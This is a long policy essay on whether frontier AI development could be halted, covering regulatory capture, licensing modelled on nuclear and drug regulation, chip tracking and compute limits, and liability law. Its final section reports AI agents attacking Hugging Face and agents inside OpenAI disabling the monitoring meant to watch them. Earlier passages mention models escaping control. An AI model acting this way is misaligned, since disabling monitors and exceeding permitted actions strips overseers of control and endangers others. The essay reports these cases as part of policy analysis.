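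The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and serves its interests. Economists call this regulatory capture. It seldom requires bribery, because the regulated companies employ most of the experts, attend meetings consistently and have the most at stake in the details.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not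 depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now, and could prevent stronger laws later.

Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. The bill's narrow threshold also looks less cynical given that the company had just lost two products for 18 days over what was apparently a jailbreak. FRONTIER uses the same numbers for its emergency power, but it would add that power to the government's existing ones, while Anthropic's draft, as reported, would allow blocking only when the threshold is met. After an angry reaction from safety advocates, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), which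 suggests that the industry does not control its regulation.

The usual example of a captured regulator is the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law required it both to promote nuclear power and to make it safe, and critics thought the commission treated safety as an obstacle. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court found that the commission had made a mockery of its duty to consider environmental harm. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department, which is where Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to put AI testing. All three current bills would give the role to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business.

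The NRC was more willing to say no. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, it issued no new operating licences for almost a year, though it let most existing reactors run. In January 1984 one of its licensing boards refused to license the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, on which the owner had spent billions, because the board did not trust the contractors' quality control. Roughly as Justice Douglas would have predicted, the board approved the plant later that year, after more inspections and hearings.

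Opponents of nuclear power gained more from the licensing process than from refused licenses. People who lived near a proposed reactor could demand a hearing, question the company's engineers and appeal against an approval. The resulting delays added to already rising costs, while demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. In 2012 the NRC approved the construction of new power reactors for the first time since 1978. Licensing helped to slow the industry, but utilities had also lost interest in building. AI companies are now very keen to build, so a licensing agency could not count on a similar loss of interest to help slow development.

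A later government can also weaken a strict regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Supporters of nuclear power think the order corrects decades of excessive caution. An AI regulator would likely face the same complaint, particularly if people come to believe that delays are causing deaths.

### A regulator that can stop research

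Drug regulation offers a closer model for halting development, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls experiments as well as sales. It gained much of that control after thalidomide, a sedative, nearly went on sale in the United States. When an American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and restarted the 60-day period, and the FDA never approved the application. Meanwhile, European doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects.

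The company did not need approval to hand out thalidomide for testing. It supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to nearly 20,000 patients, some of them pregnant. Kelsey blocked the drug's release, but its wide use continued as research. A law that licensed only the release of AI models would have a similar loophole, since a company could use an unapproved model across its whole business and call it development.

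Congress closed this gap for drugs in 1962. A company must now submit its plans and wait 30 days before it first tests a drug on people. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial may start. The FDA can impose a clinical hold during those 30 days or later if the trial exposes people to an unreasonable risk, or if the company has not provided enough information to judge the risk. Nobody new can then receive the drug, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking it. Once the company answers the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to respond, but even if it doesn't, the trial stays stopped until the agency agrees that it may resume.

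The FDA can place clinical holds on a whole line of research. In January 2003 it suspended 27 American gene-therapy trials after a second child in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like illness. It acted before any American patient had fallen ill in this way, and the companies and universities running the trials did not have to agree among themselves to stop. The agency consulted outside experts within weeks and later let some of the work continue under stricter conditions. An equivalent power over AI would let an agency suspend every training run of a certain kind because one company's model had escaped its controls. Investors and scientists tolerate clinical holds partly because they have seen the FDA lift them.

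Even so, much of the pressure on the FDA is to approve drugs. In October 1988 people with AIDS and their supporters protested at its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and they had a strong moral case. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines for reviewing drugs. The fees now fund around two-thirds of its work on human drugs. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. Approved drugs also tend to stay on the market. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years until its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

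Drug regulation is an imperfect comparison for AI. A drug trial needs volunteers, hospitals and ethics committees, who can all raise an alarm, while an AI company can train a model privately with its own staff. Refusing one drug also leaves other companies free to develop theirs. But the FDA shows that an agency can have the power to stop research at short notice, and use it for decades, without destroying the industry or coming under its control.

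### Keeping out small companies

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford the lawyers and the delay. In 1a3orn's story, this leaves three corporations running most of the economy. The effect on frontier models is probably small at present. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and any firm that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for a license application.

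It would grow if the law had to cover models that need less computation. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in three years and would then fall outside FRONTIER. July's text tells officials to allow for such advances when they set the threshold, but lets them only raise it. That spares small companies, but the law would miss a growing number of dangerous models as methods improved. If officials could lower the threshold to keep a halt in place, each reduction would bring more universities and start-ups under the rules. They could ease this trade-off, though not avoid it entirely, by exempting work that poses little danger, such as research on how existing models function.

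### What makes refusal possible

The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on one proposed framework, observes that a gate of this kind "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It suggests that with so few companies to watch, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. Private assessors could also become another group with a stake in development, because a halt would leave them with little to assess. Under FRONTIER, a verifier would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the fault and recommended a remedy. This penalises leniency after the fact but does not make up for the income verifiers would lose if training stopped.

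An agency's capacity to review applications matters less if unanswered applications count as refused, but that rule would also delay harmless work. The FDA's compromise may suit AI better. Under a similar system, small training runs could start after a short wait, the largest would need explicit approval, and anything the agency had suspended would stay suspended until the agency lifted the suspension.

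The standard for approval can undo the power to refuse. FRONTIER defines acceptable precautions as those under which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that promises to cure cancer could use that definition to justify a great deal of risk, and the verifier would certify that the risk was worth taking. Regulators have to consider benefits at some point, but a law could require the developer to show first that it can keep the model under control, and ask about benefits only if it succeeds.

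Who can appeal a licensing decision also affects how an agency decides. If only the applicant can sue, officials risk a lawsuit only when they refuse, and over the years they will come to favour approval. Nuclear licensing let other people challenge approvals, which is one reason it became so slow. An AI law could give that right to state attorneys general or a few recognised public-interest groups, with a short deadline for filing, so that a mistaken approval carried some of the same legal risk as a mistaken refusal.

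## Does tracking chips make a halt enforceable?

An agency that refuses to license a training run still has to stop the company from going ahead without a licence. Chips are easier to track than researchers, who can work anywhere, or datasets and ideas, which anyone can copy in minutes. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips, each about as expensive as a car, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

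In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use these facts to develop the fullest plan so far, the Compute Pause Button. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. They want an international body to forbid training above a set amount of compute. To enforce the limit, they combine devices that restrict what chips can do, records of where chips are and who uses them, and laws on who may make or buy them. They admit that compute is only an indirect measure of danger. But officials can count it before a model exists, whereas capability tests can detect only the dangers their designers thought of.

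### From the factory to the off switch

The plan starts with a registry, to which chipmakers would report how many powerful chips they produce and who buys them. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central database would record its owner, location, declared use and every later transfer. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to the tracking of nuclear material, but note that factories make millions of AI chips a year, the chips are easy to carry, and most are used for harmless work.

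A registry shows only where a chip is supposed to be. Officials could check where it actually is by having it answer a signal from a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second of the signal being sent must come from less than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shanghai therefore cannot pass for one in Singapore unless someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

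The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require checks on chips' location, though the Commerce Department could choose inspections or company statements instead of signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls that Nvidia's engineers were much less concerned in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him summarizing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

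A developer can also rent chips, so cloud companies would have to check their customers. Banks already do this to prevent money laundering, and the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for doing it badly. A cloud company would verify who wanted a large amount of compute and what for, keep records, and refuse customers who lacked approval. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required part of this from overseas data centres that might serve Chinese companies.

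Customer checks do not help when a developer trains on its own chips, as the largest developers often do. Officials would then depend on the developer to report the run. The European Union requires such reports for models intended for its market. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations and data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

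Inspectors would compare these reports with what they found on site. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, noticed in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" audits. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

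These steps give officials information, but none of them stops a chip from working. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that need a renewable operating licence. Each chip would carry an allowance of computation and, after using it up, would shut down or slow drastically until the authority issued a new one. The authority could deliver licences on a memory stick, so the method would work at sites with no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later.

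Whether refusing to renew licences would stop a training run depends heavily on how long each licence lasts. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. A company with 100,000 of them and a fresh 30-day allowance on each would have 3 million chip-days, enough to finish the run even if the authority refused every renewal from then on. With a seven-day allowance, it could complete about a quarter of the run. The allowance would also need an expiry date, because a company that expected a halt could otherwise save up computation by leaving chips idle.

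Al Ramiah and colleagues think chipmakers could add such licences to existing chips through a software update within a year, but they rate that version's tamper resistance as low. A more secure version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. The second processor could also issue a receipt for each computation, so that an inspector could add up all the computation that went into a model. This version needs several years of research. Barnett and colleagues similarly list controls built into the hardware among the measures that had no working prototype in 2025.

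The weaker version might still be enough to enforce a halt within the United States. An American company with thousands of employees, a share price and inspectors in the building would be taking a big risk if it hacked its own chips to evade a legal order, though a foreign intelligence service would readily take the same risk.

| Step | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover a run in the United States? |
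|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Design, with reporting required for some exports | Only if Congress created one for chips at home |
| Location checks | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | No, exported chips only |
| Cloud customer checks | In law for overseas data centres that may serve Chinese companies | No |
| Reports of large runs | In law in the EU, revoked in the United States | Only if the developer plans to sell in Europe |
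| Inspection | In use for some exports, and an option in the Chip Security Act | No |
| Renewable operating licence | Design | Yes, if the law required it for all chips |

### The same ability from fewer chips

Suppose a law forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that some current models have already passed. An H200 running at about 40 per cent of its top speed, which is typical in training, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The largest legal run therefore takes

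10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or some 32,000 chips for 90 days. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are a little more than twice as fast, so about 14,000 of them would do the same work. A company cannot easily hide either number.

But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the plausible range was five to 14 months. They measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what the models can do. The pace has probably increased since then. Anthropic now expects progress to be twice as fast, and if that applies to training methods, the halving time would drop from eight months to four.

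| Compute needed halves every | H200 chips needed after two years | Blackwell chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32,000 | 14,000 |
| 14 months | 9,800 | 4,400 |
| 8 months | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 5 months | 1,200 | 510 |
| 4 months | 500 | 220 |

On the middle estimate, a training run that needs 32,000 H200s today will need 4,000 in two years. By then, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent. To keep the same cap on capability, officials would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the original.

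Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. They want regulators to be able to do this quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the thresholds in the AI Act without a new law. The panel would always be somewhat late, because it would learn about a better method only after someone had used it, and developers would have good reason to keep their best methods secret.

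A training run that uses fewer chips is also easier to spread across several sites. Engineers used to need very fast connections between all the chips in a run, so some proposals would enforce a halt by capping the speed of those connections. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced models of similar quality. A developer might therefore split 4,000 chips among ten ordinary buildings. Officials who only counted the chips at each site would miss the run, so they would have to add up computation across sites and over time.

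If the compute needed for training halved every eight months, it would halve 15 times in a ten-year halt. 2¹⁵ is about 33,000, so by the end a single H200 could do the 90-day run alone. This almost certainly overstates the gains in efficiency, because researchers test new methods by training models, and a halt that took away most of their chips would slow them down. There may also be a limit to how efficient training can become. But a limit on compute clearly works best in its first few years. After that, governments would also have to restrict research or monitor much smaller computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers, but they say this depends on dangerous work continuing to need a lot of compute.

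Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Leading-edge chip factories are few, large and fragile, and rival countries could check for themselves that the factories had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. That seems optimistic, because all the chips already made would remain. If training methods improved at even half their past rate, those chips would support runs equivalent to about 180 times as much compute after ten years. For the delay to last decades, progress in methods would have to become very slow once new chips stopped arriving.

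### How well does anyone track chips now?

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He was talking about China, and he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang had previously said there was no evidence of diversion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026).

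Part of the difficulty is that Nvidia sells most of its chips to computer manufacturers, not directly to the people who use them. The manufacturers build the chips into servers, which they sell to data centres and cloud firms. Huang gave this explanation at the hearing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). The explanation is true, but it is also convenient for Nvidia, which earns money on a chip wherever it ends up. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) noted that in October, US officials had reportedly found gaps in the company's checks on its customers.

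EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions alleging that smugglers used companies that looked legitimate, routed goods through Southeast Asia and relabelled them. It also mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, which would contain nearly 17,000 chips if each held the usual eight. That is about half of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs today and four times what an equally capable model may need in two years. Smuggling that is a nuisance now could therefore defeat a halt later, even if the smugglers got no better at it.

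Chinese companies can rent chips in a neighbouring country instead of smuggling them, and the rule of 19 November targets this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule's official text, requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to a company based in China. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the deal.

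Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, at one data centre or across several that operate as one. The limit is strict, since 760 H200s would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. But it is also fixed, and if methods improve at Ho and colleagues' middle rate, in about three and a half years the same 760 chips will be able to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

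The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a broader measure issued in January 2025 that the Trump administration never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. Officials can therefore monitor some data centres in Asia more closely, but they have given up a legal basis for tracking chips almost everywhere outside the United States.

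Congress may pass more measures on chips. By October, the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Leaders want the final version to include three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Commerce Department still allows H200 sales there case by case. On the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed from a lawmaker. None of the three measures was law by 5 December.

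Under the March text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to start requiring location checks, even if the defence bill passes at once. Chips already abroad might not be covered unless they changed hands.

### Are export controls a step towards a halt or a way to win?

Chip export controls and location checks could make a halt easier to achieve and enforce. Export officials are learning how chips move, which intermediaries lie and what a data centre's customer records look like. If Congress requires location checks, Nvidia will have to build them, and it could then add them to every chip it makes at little extra cost. The controls also let officials deny chips to a company, a physical power that most other AI policies don't provide. And they may lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States more time to stop first and negotiate with China.

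The politicians behind the controls mostly want them to help America win the AI race, not halt it. In his opening statement, Scott said that "Losing this race is not an option" and that sitting it out was not an option either (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security promises to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. A senator who votes for chip tracking so that America can win will probably object if an agency uses the same records to stop an American company.

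Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also supports strict controls, but she told the same hearing, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence." The two senators closely resemble Akbar's imagined coalition, whose members back the same cut to a police budget for incompatible reasons. Whether the chip records ever help to impose a halt may depend on which senator's successor is writing the rules in five years.

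Tracking could also lead to more chips abroad. Officials who can see where a shipment ends up will find it easier to approve the next one, and Nvidia can tell foreign governments and Congress that its products are secure. Each new data centre adds workers and customers who would lose something in a halt. This entrenches AI development, though less than certifying a model as safe does, because a location check shows only where a chip is, and nobody is likely to mistake that for proof that the model running on it is harmless.

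A more serious objection from critics of the controls is that Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. Huawei and its competitors then gain revenue and experience, and the chips they make are never listed in an American registry and don't respond to an American signal. The objection has some merit, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the first American controls of October 2022, and it would probably have pursued that goal anyway, perhaps more slowly. Controls on chipmaking machines, the subject of the third measure in the defence bill, instead make Chinese production harder.

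The damage to trust may matter more for a halt than the number of Chinese chips, because a treaty would need the United States and China to accept checks on their data centres. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. A year later, when congressional leaders moved to put the three chip measures in the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials who have spent years warning about American devices in chips will find it awkward to recommend a treaty based on them.

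As a partial answer, Al Ramiah and colleagues want the designs of the supervising processor and its sealed case to be public, so that engineers from every country can check that the device does only what the treaty allows. Such a device would suit a joint halt much better than one that a single country designed to keep chips from the other. It would also take longer, and the American measures will probably be in place first.

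### What would it take to stop a run at home?

Existing chip rules would not help the agency much in the earlier example, where a company is training a dangerous model on 100,000 chips at two American sites. Nobody needed an export licence because the chips never left the country, and no cloud provider checked the company as a customer because it owns the chips. The Chip Security Act would not change this, because its March text covers only chips that a company exports or moves within a foreign country.

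The agency could find the two sites anyway. Companies announce their largest data centres, utilities know who is drawing hundreds of megawatts, and Nvidia's invoices would supply most of the remaining information. The main obstacle in the first weeks of a domestic halt would therefore be legal. Congress would have to forbid training above a limit without permission, or authorise an official to stop it, and make both the developer and the data centre's owner responsible for complying. Export law is a poor substitute because it applies only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign national.

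Tracking matters if the company, or someone else, tries to continue in secret. The agency would need a registry of domestic chips, including those that start-ups, universities and cloud companies own, and would need to know about resales. To tell training apart from other work, inspectors would need to see logs of which jobs ran, for how long and on how many chips.

A company's existing models might help it find more efficient ways to train, so inspectors would also need authority to examine large-scale internal use of those models. Operating licences would have to specify the kinds of computation a chip may perform as well as the amount. Nobody has yet built a chip that can reliably enforce such a licence.

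If the law exempted the military, a registry could still list the military's chips in a classified section. A few members of Congress or a treaty partner's inspectors could read that section and at least see whether the military's stock of chips was growing.

Operating licences would give whoever issues them a great deal of power. A president could let a critic's licences lapse and call it a technical delay. Nvidia would probably hold the keys used to sign licences for its chips, though it earns almost nothing from chips that governments have switched off. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that several parties hold the keys to finished models, so that nobody can release one alone, and the same method could work for licences. The number of signatures needed to renew a licence would then largely determine how easy a halt was. If every key-holder had to sign, any one of them could stop all the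 chips by refusing, even out of spite, whereas if one signature were enough, the chips would keep running until every key-holder agreed to stop them.

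## Does liability stop developers, or set a price for continuing?

A licensing law or a chip registry does nothing until an official decides to use it, whereas liability law lets anyone a company injures take it to court. The usual remedy is damages, a payment to make up for the harm. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful and, if the damages look large enough, a reason not to build the model. But the company still makes that decision, by weighing the damages against its profits.

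### The price of an accident

Under negligence, the ordinary rule in American law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a common test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would write a similar duty into federal law and require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

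Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule to blasting and a few other unusually dangerous activities. A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would extend it to frontier models.

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from its next model, which has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. Spending $3 billion on precautions would cut that chance to 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the company's expected damages are $5 billion without the precautions and $1 billion with them. The company therefore buys the precautions, because it expects to keep $6 billion with them and $5 billion without them.

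Under negligence, the developer also buys the precautions, because they cost $3 billion and prevent $4 billion of expected harm, so a court would consider them reasonable. It then owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, and expects to keep $7 billion. The developer continues under either rule. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant should have acted more carefully, and seldom whether it should have acted at all.

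Now suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, but the company can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected damages under strict liability are the same as before, so it makes the same choice.

| Expected result, in billions of dollars | Harm of $100bn, company can pay it all | Harm of $1tn, company can pay $100bn | Harm of $1tn, company can pay $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|
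| Company trains without precautions | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Company trains with precautions | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Company stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company's profit minus all harm, given its best choice | 6 | −3 | −40 |

In the second case everyone together would be better off if the company stopped, yet it expects to make $6 billion by continuing. In the third, the company has so little to lose that it skips the precautions as well. (The last row leaves out what customers gain from the model, which could be a great deal.)

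If *p* is the chance of an accident, *H* the harm, *A* the most the company can pay and *Π* its expected profit, then without precautions the company has a financial reason to stop only if

*p* × min(*H*, *A*) > *Π*.

Liability will not make a company that can pay at most $100 billion give up $10 billion of profit unless the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent, even if the disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and the company would pay nothing.

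Some bills would raise *A* by making other firms pay. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would let victims recover from the business that deployed a system if the developer is insolvent, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorise joint and several liability across the supply chain, so that a victim could collect the whole sum from any firm found responsible. Large customers would then have reason to scrutinise a model before buying it. But even several big companies together could not cover the damages in the worst cases.

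### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts collect damages before a catastrophe, because they could not collect them afterwards. A company whose model caused a smaller accident of a kind that could have been catastrophic would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, a condition Weil would drop.

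In the second case above, a company that takes precautions still has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, of which victims could never collect $900 billion. The expected uncollectible harm is $9 billion. If one training run in ten leads to a near miss, a court could charge $90 billion for each one, because

0.10 × $90 billion = $9 billion.

The company would now expect to pay $3 billion for precautions, $1 billion in ordinary damages and $9 billion for near misses. The total, $13 billion, is $3 billion more than its profit, so it would stop.

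The calculation depends on how often near misses happen. If only one run in 50 produced a near miss, the court would have to charge the company $450 billion, which it could not pay. So the method works worst against disasters that come without warning. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert put that chance at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the awards they recommended would differ a hundredfold.

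The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. There the court upheld a $10 million award, about 526 times the actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But if the victim of a near miss had lost $10 million, a $90 billion award would be 9,000 times the loss.

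A company would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses, so Weil's proposal needs a law that makes companies report them.

He would also require developers to carry insurance, with coverage that grows with the harm a model could do. In the example, a policy covering $1 trillion would cost at least $10 billion even with the precautions, and the company would stop before any accident happened. A law could also forbid training until the company had a policy. Insurers could then prevent a training run by refusing cover, although an insurer earns its premium only if the run goes ahead.

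Insurers could not pay $1 trillion either. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, put worldwide insured losses from natural disasters in 2024 at $137 billion. A legislature that insisted on full cover would in effect ban the training. To avoid that, it would have to accept less cover or have the government provide the rest.

### Who can ask a court to stop a company?

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and a judge can fine it repeatedly or jail its executives. The company therefore can't choose to pay and carry on. But an injunction binds only the defendants and those acting with them, and it covers only the conduct specified in the order.

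People who fear a future disaster will find it hard to get an injunction to prevent it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a driver named Adolph Lyons until he passed out. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but refused to consider an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Anyone who told a federal court that superintelligence might kill them would face the same objection.

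If a court hears the case, the plaintiff must usually show that money would not make up for the harm and that an order would serve the public interest. The first is easy to argue about a catastrophe, but the second is harder. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on naval sonar that might injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits because it gave more weight to the navy's need to train. AI developers with defence contracts would make a similar argument.

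Judges also dislike closing valuable businesses. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant was a nuisance to its neighbours but let it keep running if it paid them $185,000. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. One judge objected that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong".

Even so, outsiders have stopped research in this way. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California field trial of genetically engineered bacteria at the request of the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin and others, and an appeals court upheld the order the following year. They did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous, because the National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, had approved the trial without adequately studying its environmental effects, which federal law required it to do. An American AI company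 needs no federal approval to start a training run, so opponents have none to challenge, though a licensing law could change that.

### California's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue more easily, because some state laws let them act for the public without a personal injury. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

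In the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by neglecting safeguards and misleading the public about safety. That law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Only public officials and people who have lost money or property can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it caused them some special harm.

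Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He also wants them to return money they obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on what counts as one violation. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators. If a judge counted each incident once for each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, counting each misleading communication about its surgical mesh as a separate violation.

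Bonta's complaint asks for orders that OpenAI end the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance, and this is the request that could affect development. The complaint covers much more than OpenAI's products. It alleges that the company "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order based on that complaint could cover training and testing, which most of the government's interventions in 2026 left alone.

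A court order would probably set conditions. For example, a judge might forbid OpenAI to test models that can hack except on isolated machines, and OpenAI could comply and continue. A stricter order could halt the company's frontier development. Boone reports that Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had found agents inside the company disabling the monitoring meant to watch them, and had later published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. If a judge barred OpenAI from training any model it could not reliably monitor, and nobody knew how to monitor the next one, OpenAI would have to stop, but other developers could carry on. OpenAI's spokesperson has already complained that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

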